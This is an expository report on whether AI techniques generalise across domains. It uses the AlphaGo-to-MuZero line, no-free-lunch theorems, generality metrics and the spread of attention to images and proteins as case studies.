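# Telling AI techniques that generalise from techniques that only grow more specialised

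## The question, and what counts as one technique

An AI technique is a reusable way of building or improving AI systems, such as a search method, a network design or a training procedure. A system is a particular program or trained model, and it usually combines many techniques. Most techniques begin in one domain, a set of tasks that share inputs, rules and measures of success, such as chess or machine translation. Some techniques spread to other domains. Researchers in machine translation developed the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh each part of its input by relevance, and engineers now use it in systems for images, speech and computer code. Other techniques stay in their first domain. Chess programmers spent years tuning tables that give a knight or a bishop a value for each square it can stand on, and these tables are of no use in translation.

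Predicting where AI will work next depends partly on whether techniques that generalise have done more for the field than techniques that only grow more specialised. If general techniques drive progress, we can expect success in a few areas to spread to many, because the same methods will work in other areas with modest effort. If most progress comes from refinements that help only in the areas they were made for, each area will need its own advances, and a victory at Go isn't evidence that AI will succeed elsewhere.

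Before we can use evidence to judge whether a technique generalised, we have to say which technique we mean, because the same piece of work fits several descriptions. For the line of game-playing programs from AlphaGo to MuZero, the answer depends heavily on which description we choose.

### Some basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program measures the error in the network's outputs and adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce it. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, distinguishes two sources of the error signal. In supervised learning, the examples come with target answers, such as a photograph with its label. In reinforcement learning, the program learns from the rewards or losses that follow its own actions, without target answers.

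A program searches when it looks through many possible sequences of steps before choosing one. It can do this without having learned anything, and a trained network can answer in a single pass without searching.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text; the large ones can also answer questions and write programs. Developers build language models in two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. Post-training is everything done afterwards to prepare the model for use, often including reinforcement learning. Researchers compare AI systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and they measure a proposed improvement against a standard method, called the baseline.

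### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program must therefore judge a position without playing it out to the end and look only at the moves that seem promising.

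DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo to do both with neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a pipeline with four trained parts. The first was a "policy network", trained on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server to predict the human expert's next move. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The second was a copy of this network that played against earlier versions of itself and shifted, by reinforcement learning, towards moves that won. It beat the original in more than 80% of games. The third was a "value network", which predicts the winner from a position. Training it on complete human games failed because it memorised the outcomes, so the team generated another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game.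 The fourth was a crude move-chooser built on small local patterns, some of them designed by hand. It matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

Monte Carlo tree search joined the parts together. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. At each position s in the tree it follows the move a with the highest value of

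Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of playing that move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but keeps trying them only if the results are good. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it evaluates the new position with the value network and also with a rollout, in which the crude move-chooser quickly plays the game to the end. AlphaGo combined the two evaluations, and equal weights worked best. After many such passes, it played the move the search had tried most often.

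AlphaGo played only Go. It beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, dispensed with most of this. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games, the hand-designed features, the separate value network and the rollouts. What was left was one network that takes the stones on the board, with their recent history, and returns both a set of move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. The important change was to put the search inside the training. In every position of a self-play game, the search starts from the network's suggestions and comes back with better ones, a new set of probabilities π. The game ends with an actual result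 z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the predicted winner towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search supplies better targets, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil.

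Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the simplifications also made the system "more general", though at the time it had only played Go. In the research paper, Silver and colleagues were more exact. They listed the knowledge that "would need to be replaced" before the program could learn another game of the same mathematical type: the rules, the scoring convention, the grid shape of the input, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. This list amounts to an estimate, made before anyone had published an attempt, of the adaptation cost, which is the human work, data and computing needed to make a technique work in a new domain.

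In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had predicted the chance of winning, but chess has draws, so AlphaZero predicts the expected result. The team also stopped rotating and reflecting positions, because chess pawns move in only one direction. They dropped the requirement that a new network win by a margin of 55% before it could generate games. They used the same settings for all three games, except for some exploratory noise, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves.

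AlphaZero kept more domain knowledge than its name suggests. The team supplied the rules in full and wrote a separate board encoding for each game, with 17 input layers for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. They also trained a separate network for each game, from a random start. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, even though it no longer used the symmetries of the board. Generality does not seem to have weakened its play there, though the full-strength AlphaGo Zero, which it did not face in that match, had trained for far longer. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that one architecture could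 play all three games.

AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, to determine which moves were legal, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced all three uses with a model it learns. One function turns observations into an internal state. A second takes that state and a candidate action and returns the next state and any immediate reward. A third gives the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network did. The internal state need not resemble a board, as long as it supports good predictions of rewards, moves and results. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position from the real game.

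With this change, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it also worked on 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning methods had done badly. It outscored the previous best program, R2D2, in 42 of the 57. Some settings differed between the board games and Atari. The search ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. The Atari version took in the last 32 screen frames, while the Go version took in the last eight boards, and the Atari version used a different error measure for rewards and values. The method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

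| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games in training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-designed features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fast rollouts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search inside the training loop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules supplied to the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for legal moves in the current position |
| Games covered | Go | Go | Go, chess, shogi | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

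### One program, several descriptions

AlphaGo Zero was not a general technique if the name refers to the trained network. That network takes a 19 by 19 grid of stones and returns a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, so it cannot accept a chess position. Although Eliezer Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, he conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

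If they mean the training procedure, the technique looks more general. Much the same procedure learned chess and shogi after researchers gave it new rules and a new encoding and removed a few Go-specific practices. Its range was then wide, but limited to two-player games with no hidden information, where one side's gain equals the other's loss and the rules are known in advance. MuZero's learned model removed the need to know the rules and allowed single-player games. People have since used MuZero outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a study by Mandhane and colleagues that applied it to rate control in video compression, which means deciding how many bits to use for each part of a video.

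If the technique is "neural networks with search", it covers even more work, including the original AlphaGo, which used human games and hand-made patterns, and a great deal that owes nothing to DeepMind. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues make a similarly broad claim about the field's history. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a program on the changes in its own successive predictions, began with a checkers program, and Monte Carlo tree search began with Go; "very similar algorithms", they write, later proved effective in video games, robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. The examples are real, but the claim depends heavily on what counts as "very similar". A strict reader could count the later algorithms as new techniques, and would then see less generalising in the same history.

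The components of a system can also be counted as techniques, and a single Go program can combine one that came from another field with one that had already spread to others. AlphaGo Zero's network used residual blocks, a design from image recognition in which each block adds a correction to its input and passes the sum along. Part of the program's strength at Go came from this design. When the team compared network designs on the same data, switching to residual blocks added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. The program also used tree search, which had spread from Go to other fields before AlphaGo appeared. Silver and colleagues noted in 2016 that its introduction in Go had led to advances in planning, scheduling and constraint satisfaction.

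The parts of a technique can also matter to different degrees in different places. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero more time to search, its play in Go kept improving well beyond the search times used in training. Across the Atari games the gain was slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program already played well with a single one. But when the team replaced the search-based training with a standard method that learns without search, and tried it on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search therefore seems to have helped in Atari mainly by improving training, though this is only a reasonable guess because the training comparison covers one game.

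### Building blocks and task-general systems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a distinction that removes some of the confusion. In a discussion of Eric Drexler's work, somebody suggested that generality should not be an advantage on Drexler's view, which expects many separate AI services rather than a single general agent. Shah replied that it depends on what is supposed to be general. He agreed that a system specialised for surgery would do better than one with a broad understanding of the world that was used only for surgery. In machine translation, however, Google Translate replaced older designs, which worked out the grammatical tree of each sentence before translating it, with neural networks that learn the whole job from examples. The network is a general component of a product that still only translates.

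So on Shah's reading, Drexler's position is compatible with poor returns to systems that are general across tasks, and still expects good returns to general building blocks. The position even depends on those building blocks, because AI systems that do AI research are supposed to produce better ones, which then improve every service. Shah added that he and Drexler probably disagree about how much generality matters, so it is safer to use the distinction than to attribute it to Drexler.

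AlphaZero is a clear example of a general block that yields specialist systems. It trained a separate network for each game, taking nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirty-four for Go. Each network started from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. A large language model, by contrast, uses one set of parameters for many kinds of task. People who cite AlphaZero as a sign that AI systems are becoming general, and people who answer that it was three separate players, can both have their facts right, because the first group is describing the block and the second the trained systems.

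A system can also be general across tasks without learning anything. Geffner contrasts learners with solvers, programs that accept any problem of a given mathematical form and compute the answer directly. A classical planner takes a description of a starting situation, some available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, whether the task is stacking blocks or routing parcels. Geffner reports that a simple planner did about as well on Atari games as a well-known deep reinforcement learning program. The planner needed no training but had to search before each move, whereas the learner could choose moves immediately once it had been trained at length. He argues that solvers are general in a way that learners are not, because a learner can handle a new problem only if it has experience of related ones. But to use a solver, somebody has to put the problem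 into the required form or supply a working simulator, and nobody knows how to do that well for surgery or translation.

This report covers techniques, so it is mostly about building blocks. Whether one trained system can do many jobs is a separate question, and evidence about one should not automatically count as evidence about the other.

### Two rules for counting techniques

A rule for deciding when two systems use the same technique would help. An obvious candidate is that they run the same code. Anyone with access to the programs can check this, which leaves little room for people to say two systems share a technique just because they want it to be true.

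The code rule, under which any change to the code makes a new technique, gives strange results for the AlphaGo line. AlphaZero differs from AlphaGo Zero in its training target, its handling of symmetry and how it chooses the network that generates the games. Under the rule, AlphaGo Zero was therefore a technique that never generalised beyond Go, and AlphaZero was a new technique that covered three games from the start. Applied strictly, the rule splits AlphaZero too, because the chess and Go versions encode the board differently. Almost any move to a new domain requires a code change, so almost no technique could generalise unless the original program was already written for several domains. A faithful rewrite in another programming language would also wrongly count as a second technique.

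The natural fix is to require only that the core of the technique stay the same and let the other parts be replaced, but then someone has to decide which parts belong to the core. Silver and colleagues wrote that they applied the same algorithm to shogi "without modification". That is fair if the algorithm is the loop of search and learning, but less fair if it includes the board encoding, since they designed a new one with separate layers for captured pieces and for dropping those pieces back on the board. They also tried replacing their structured encoding of moves in chess and shogi with a plain list. Training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical, so the hand-made encoding of moves, at least, was probably not responsible for the result.

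A different rule is that two systems share a technique when the same principle explains why they work. AlphaGo Zero works because a network with search chooses better moves than the network alone, so one can train the network to imitate the search, and repeat. The same principle explains AlphaZero and MuZero. It also explains Expert Iteration, an algorithm by Anthony, Tian and Barber that, as Geffner points out, appeared independently at about the same time as AlphaGo Zero. He describes both as learning by imitating a planner that keeps improving. Although their code has no common origin, they share an idea, and it seems right to count them as one technique.

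By the same rule, the programs named AlphaGo don't all use the same technique. The original AlphaGo is excluded because its policy network learned from human moves and then from the results of games, and the program used search only to play, not to train. The version that beat Lee Sedol is a borderline case, because its value network learned from games that the whole program had played against itself. Silver and colleagues later called this change an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master, a version from January 2017, is included because it used AlphaGo Zero's network design, search and learning algorithm, although it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features.

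I think this rule is closer to what people mean by a technique. Its weakness is that a principle can be stated as broadly as one likes, which changes both where the technique appears to have started and how far it appears to have spread. For example, Geffner and the AlphaGo Zero team both describe the method as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it. The team cites a 1960 book by Ronald Howard for this idea. Under that label, the technique's home domain, where people first developed and tuned it, is the mathematics of sequential decisions, and Go is one of the places it reached more than fifty years later.

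If the principle is broadened to "search guided by an evaluation of positions", it also covers Stockfish, the program that AlphaZero beat. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and judged them by features that people had designed for chess. Even "learning" arguably covers Stockfish, since its programmers set the weights on those features partly by automatic tuning. A label this broad includes both a program full of chess-specific refinements and the program that did without them. The claim that learning generalises is then true but almost uninformative, because any success supports it and any failure can be explained by saying that the domain needed a different kind of learning. The claim also doesn't help anyone build anything. In 2017 it was already clear that learning worked in Go, but DeepMind's team got from there to Atari by adding a specific new component, the learned model,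 which it published two years later.

A description of a technique should be less detailed than its code but specific enough that a competent engineer could build from it. It should also exclude at least one serious rival in the domain, so that there is a baseline to beat. "Train a network to imitate a tree search that the same network guides, and repeat" meets both requirements, and it excludes Stockfish and R2D2. Anyone who claims that the technique has moved to a new domain should list what people had to change. For chess and shogi, they had to supply new rules and encodings, allow for draws, and remove the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry. For Atari, they also had to replace the rules with a learned model, handle rewards that arrive during play, and change the input and search budget. The technique did not move to poker, so there are no changes to list.

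## What it means for a technique to generalise

AlphaZero's training procedure generalised from Go to chess and shogi, although none of its trained networks did. Researchers use "generalise" for several different abilities, and they often cite evidence of one in arguments about another.

### Three meanings of the word

In machine learning, to say that a trained model "generalises" usually means that it performs well on new examples of the task it was trained on. For instance, an engineer trains a classifier on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, then measures how often it errs on photographs that were not in the training set.

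A trained model can also handle new tasks without changes to its parameters. For example, a language model may be able to sort customer complaints by topic even though nobody trained it for that job.

A technique generalises when people can adapt it with modest effort to domains other than the one where they developed it, and it improves on the best method there that lacks it. The way of building a model carries over to the new domains.

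The comparison with the best rival matters because a program that plays random legal moves will run in any game, but that doesn't make it a general success. The limit on adaptation effort matters because a large enough team can make almost any method fit a new domain by replacing most of it.

A technique can have one of these abilities without the others. The chess programmers' tables of piece values could score positions that nobody had played, so they worked on new examples, but they had no use outside chess.

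### Chollet's scale, and the developer's share

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met. Systems at the lowest level do not generalise at all. One example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game, so no position can be new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task after training on many similar ones, as the cat-and-dog classifier does. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the makers did not foresee, with no further human help. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Writing before today's large language models, Chollet thought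 that only humans and possibly some other species had reached the extreme level, and that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad one.

Local generalisation corresponds to handling new examples, and the broad and extreme levels correspond to handling new tasks. The scale does not cover techniques, because it excludes the human help usually needed to move a technique to a new problem. AlphaZero's move to shogi, for example, would not count as generalisation at any level of the scale.

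Chollet's other main point, that a system's success can reflect its developers' knowledge, does apply to techniques. He calls generalisation "system-centric" if the situation is new to the system, and "developer-aware" if it is also new to the system's developers. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer could study such puzzles beforehand and write their abstract solution into the code, so Chollet credits the developer with solving them. He argues that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge also lets experimenters reach any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises. Testing on many tasks doesn't solve this problem if the developers know all the tasks in advance.

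When engineers apply a technique to a new domain, they also use their own knowledge of that domain. A good result may be due to the technique, or mostly to what the engineers knew. A fair test would give equally skilled people the same time and data to improve the baseline.

### No free lunch

A technique that beat its rivals in every possible domain would settle the matter, but a mathematical result rules it out for a large class of methods. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of points and a finite set of values. A problem is any function f that gives each point a value. A search algorithm picks points one at a time, learns the value of each, and never picks the same point twice. After m picks it has a list of values, and a performance measure c turns the list into a score. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch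 Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as follows. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of picks m, any performance measure c and any score k,

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

where both sums run over every possible function f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has found after m picks, and δ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm gets exactly the score k. Since the counts match for every k, any two algorithms have the same average score over all problems, and the same spread of scores too.

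For example, suppose four boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, which gives 16 possible fillings. An algorithm opens two boxes and succeeds if it finds a 1. Whichever two it opens, both hold 0 in four of the 16 fillings, so it succeeds in the other 12. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because among the fillings with a 0 in the first box opened, each remaining box holds a 0 in half of them.

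If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must lose to random search on others by the same total amount. Wolpert proved similar theorems for supervised learning, where the score is the error on examples outside the training set. Anyone who claims that a technique is general therefore needs to specify the set of tasks. A technique can be general across board games, or across everything people now use computers for, but no search or supervised learning method covered by these theorems can be better on every possible problem.

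The theorem counts only the points an algorithm evaluates, not how long the computation takes, and it assumes finite sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such result holds for functions of real numbers. This matters less for actual programs because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, a digital computer stores every number in a finite number of bits.

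### Why some techniques can still be general

The more important reply is that nobody cares about most possible problems. Suppose the four boxes always contain exactly two 1s, side by side, so the only possible fillings are 1100, 0110 and 0011. Opening the two middle boxes then always reveals a 1, while opening the two on the left fails on 0011. If we add back the three fillings in which the 1s are apart, every pair of boxes reveals a 1 in five cases out of six, so the middle pair no longer has an advantage.

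Igel and Toussaint show that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the points of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. For example, the set of six fillings with two 1s is closed, but the set of three with adjacent 1s is not. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of four-box problems are closed, and the proportion shrinks extremely fast as the number of points grows.

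Igel and Toussaint argue that the rare closed sets are not the ones we usually meet in practice, because most real problems involve a notion of nearness between points and some limit on how sharply values change between neighbours. Limiting the steepness of the functions, or how many separate low points they have, is enough to break the closure. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and shuffling the pixels makes a photograph look like noise.

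Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, and he never meant the uniform average to describe the world. But he thinks people take too much comfort from this. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it is used on, and knowing only that those probabilities are uneven is not enough to choose an algorithm. In the box example, we have to know that the 1s are together before we have a reason to pick the middle boxes. If we know only that some fillings are likelier than others, we have no reason to prefer any two boxes over the rest.

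I think the two sides are compatible. The tasks people care about may well share structure that a technique can exploit to beat its rivals on all of them. Saying that attention generalises is partly saying that text, images and proteins have something in common that attention can use. The theorem gives no reason to doubt this, but it does mean that we have to test attention in those domains, because no argument from the algorithm alone can establish it.

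Even testing a technique to see whether it generalises depends on an assumption. Engineers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation: they test each one on data held back from its training and keep the most accurate. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the least accurate instead, and who does just as well when results are averaged over all possible problems. Nobody chooses algorithms this way, because everyone expects an algorithm that does well on held-back data to do well on further data. But Wolpert notes that no one has ever formally stated the assumption this requires. We rely on a similar assumption whenever we expect a technique that worked in three domains to work in a fourth.

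Researchers also have to choose the set of tasks, and their choice can be haphazard. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined two benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. They argue that if these benchmarks measured general ability, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, the tasks looked more like "samples of convenience", put together from whatever was easily available. Raji, Bender and colleagues don't deny that such benchmarks are useful. But it takes more evidence than a better score on ImageNet to show an improvement in vision.

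### A measure of generality for systems

Another way to deal with the choice of tasks is to order them by difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, compare two calculators. One can multiply only even numbers, so it would not seem general, since it fails at problems as easy as 3 times 5. The other is an ordinary pocket calculator. Its display has too few digits for many multiplications, but we still call it general at multiplication because it fails only beyond a certain difficulty.

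Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the average success of a system on tasks of that difficulty, from 0 to 1. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve. The system's capability is the area under it,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

and a second quantity gives more weight to successes at higher difficulties,

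M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh.

Both integrals run from zero difficulty upwards. The spread of the curve, S, and the generality, Γ, are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S.

For a given capability, M is smallest when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. In that case 2M equals Ψ², the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The table compares three imaginary systems with the same capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

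| System | Ψ | M | S | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves every task above difficulty 5 and none below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

People sometimes describe the measure as the steepness of the curve, because a smooth curve that falls more steeply as tasks get harder means higher generality. Steepness is only a rough guide, since real curves are often jagged and have no single slope. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the spread for that reason.

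The measure can identify specialists that an average score would hide. The team compared 48 people and 12 programs on letter-series puzzles, which ask for the next or a missing letter in a sequence. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed on easy ones with a different pattern.

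The result still depends on how one measures difficulty. The team also analysed 419 classifiers on a well-known set of 150 iris flowers. When they defined a flower's difficulty by how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to another species, the most general classifier was a kind of decision tree. When they used the number of yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine. The measure therefore requires choosing a difficulty scale instead of tasks and weights, though that choice may be easier to defend.

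It also measures systems, while our question is about techniques. We can only draw the curve for something that attempts the tasks, and a technique can't do that until somebody builds a system with it. The system's successes then reflect all of its techniques, its training data and its developers' work. The formula has no baseline, so it can't show how much worse the system would have done without the technique, and it doesn't include the effort of adaptation.

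A partial exception is Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's analysis, which applied an earlier version of the measure to about 40 learning methods across a set of Atari games, treating each method like a person taking a test. When a method trains a fresh network on each game, its score describes the training procedure more than any one network, which is close to what we want. But they counted a method as successful when it matched human players, so the analysis doesn't isolate what any single technique added. They also had to drop eight of the 49 games because the results couldn't show which method was better. No method reached the human level in seven of them, and every method did in the other.

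### Two techniques in four domains

The natural measure of a technique is its gain over the baseline in each domain, but those gains are hard to summarise. Suppose techniques A and B were both developed in domain 1. A raises the score by 8 points in each of four domains, while B raises it by 32 points in domain 1 and has no effect in the other three. Both have an average gain of 8 points.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Mean, equal weights | Mean, domain 1 weighted 0.7 |
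|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 22.4 |

With equal weights, A and B have the same mean gain, although A has clearly generalised and B has not. An average gain therefore cannot measure generality by itself. The same problem arises for models. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a weighted set of tasks, but argues that this average is not enough, because models with equal averages can fail on different tasks.

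Weighting the domains makes the comparison worse. If domain 1 accounts for most of the work people want done, we might give it a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. B then averages 0.7 × 32 = 22.4 points against 8 for A. B is more valuable than A under these weights, but it is still the more specialised technique.

We can avoid the weights by counting the domains in which a technique helps, but the count depends on where we draw the boundaries. A helps in all four domains and B in only one. If we split domain 1 into four narrower domains and B gains 32 points in each, B's coverage rises from 1 in 4 to 4 in 7, or 57%. If every domain counts equally, its mean gain also rises, from 8 points to about 18. Dividing domain 1's original weight among its parts would keep the mean at 8, but the coverage would still more than double.

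El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. One could describe its use as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next piece of text, and how general-purpose the model looks depends on the description. Economists who score patents by how many technical fields later cite them must similarly decide what counts as a field.

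Keeping to one definition of a domain makes it harder to inflate the number of domains in which a technique works. Chess openings and chess endgames share the same rules and the same measure of success, so they count as one domain, and listing them separately doesn't make B a general technique. The definition won't settle every case. Translation from English into French and into Japanese could be one domain or two, so whoever counts the domains should at least define their boundaries before seeing the results.

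The points may not be comparable either. The table would show a rise from 50% to 58% correct and a rise from 90% to 98% as the same 8-point gain, although the first removes about a sixth of the errors and the second removes four-fifths.

The time it takes to adapt a technique to new domains can reverse the ranking. Suppose moving A to each new domain takes six months, and the same team could have gained 6 points by working on the baseline instead. A's net advantage in each new domain is then 2 points, and its mean over the four domains falls to (8 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.5. B stays in domain 1, so its mean remains 8. If each move takes only a month, and a month of work on the baseline gains 1 point, A's mean is 7.25.

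This suggests that the effort of moving a technique to a new domain is "modest" if the technique gains more there than the same effort would have gained without it. It would also be useful to recognise a specialist early, because if teams spend six months trying B in each of the other three domains before giving up, its mean is (32 − 6 − 6 − 6) / 4 = 3.5, no better than A's.

### How attention works

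Attention is the standard example of a technique that generalised. It was developed to solve a specific problem in machine translation. Around 2014, neural translation systems used one network to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. The reading network had to compress every sentence into a list of numbers of the same fixed length, and translation quality fell on long sentences.

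Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck in a 2014 paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their system kept a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a relevance score, converted the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the vectors. It learned to score relevance from the same example translations it used to learn everything else, without labels showing which words correspond. On English-to-French translation, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 with the earlier design to 26.8 with the new one when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

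*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer. Earlier systems had added attention to networks that read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer dropped the word-by-word reading and let every position in a sequence attend directly to every other.

Each position i produces three vectors by multiplying its current vector by matrices learned in training. The query q represents what the position is looking for, the key k what it can be matched on, and the value v what it passes along. The relevance of position j to position i is the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length d. An exponential function turns the scores into weights:

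w(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(l) / √d),

where the sum runs over all positions l. The output at position i is the weighted sum Σ w(i, j) · v(j) over all positions j. If there are three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is mostly the value from the first position with some of the others mixed in. The division by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would put almost all the weight on one position and make training harder.

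A Transformer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, so one set of weights can reflect grammar, for example, and another meaning. It then passes each position through a small ordinary network and repeats the whole process in successive layers. Attention alone does not use word order, so the designers added a code for each word's position. They also block the model from attending to words it has not yet written as it produces a translation.

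The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. In the same paper, the team also tested it on parsing English sentences, which means working out their grammatical structure. With little tuning for that task, it beat all but one of the earlier parsers in their comparison. Researchers have since proposed many changes to the design, but today's language models still use a recognisable form of its central attention step.

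### What people had to change for images and proteins

Nothing in the formula is specific to words. It needs a set of vectors and, where order or place matters, some way to encode position. This is a large part of why engineers could apply it to other kinds of data, though they still had to decide what the vectors should represent.

Giving a Transformer one vector for each pixel of an image takes too much computation, because every position attends to every other and the work grows with the square of the number of positions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 50,176 positions, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. The 2020 paper *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, by Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turned each square into one vector, which leaves 196 positions and 38,416 pairs. It added position codes and an extra vector from which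 to read the answer, and otherwise kept very close to the Transformer used for text.

The Transformer's larger drawback was how much data it needed. The best image systems of the time were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every place in the image. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The Transformer had to learn most of this from examples. When it trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When it first trained on about 300 million pictures, its largest version reached 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection, and it needed about a quarter of the computing. So attention passed the test in images, but only with a very large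 collection of pictures. Chollet's warning about gaining skill through more data applies here, although the convolutional network had the same data and did slightly worse with it.

Research on proteins shows how much the work of adapting a technique can vary within one field. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. In work that began to appear in 2019, Rives and colleagues treated the amino acids as letters and trained a Transformer to fill in hidden ones across 250 million protein sequences. They changed very little apart from the alphabet and the data. The model's learned features were better than the best existing ones for predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds.

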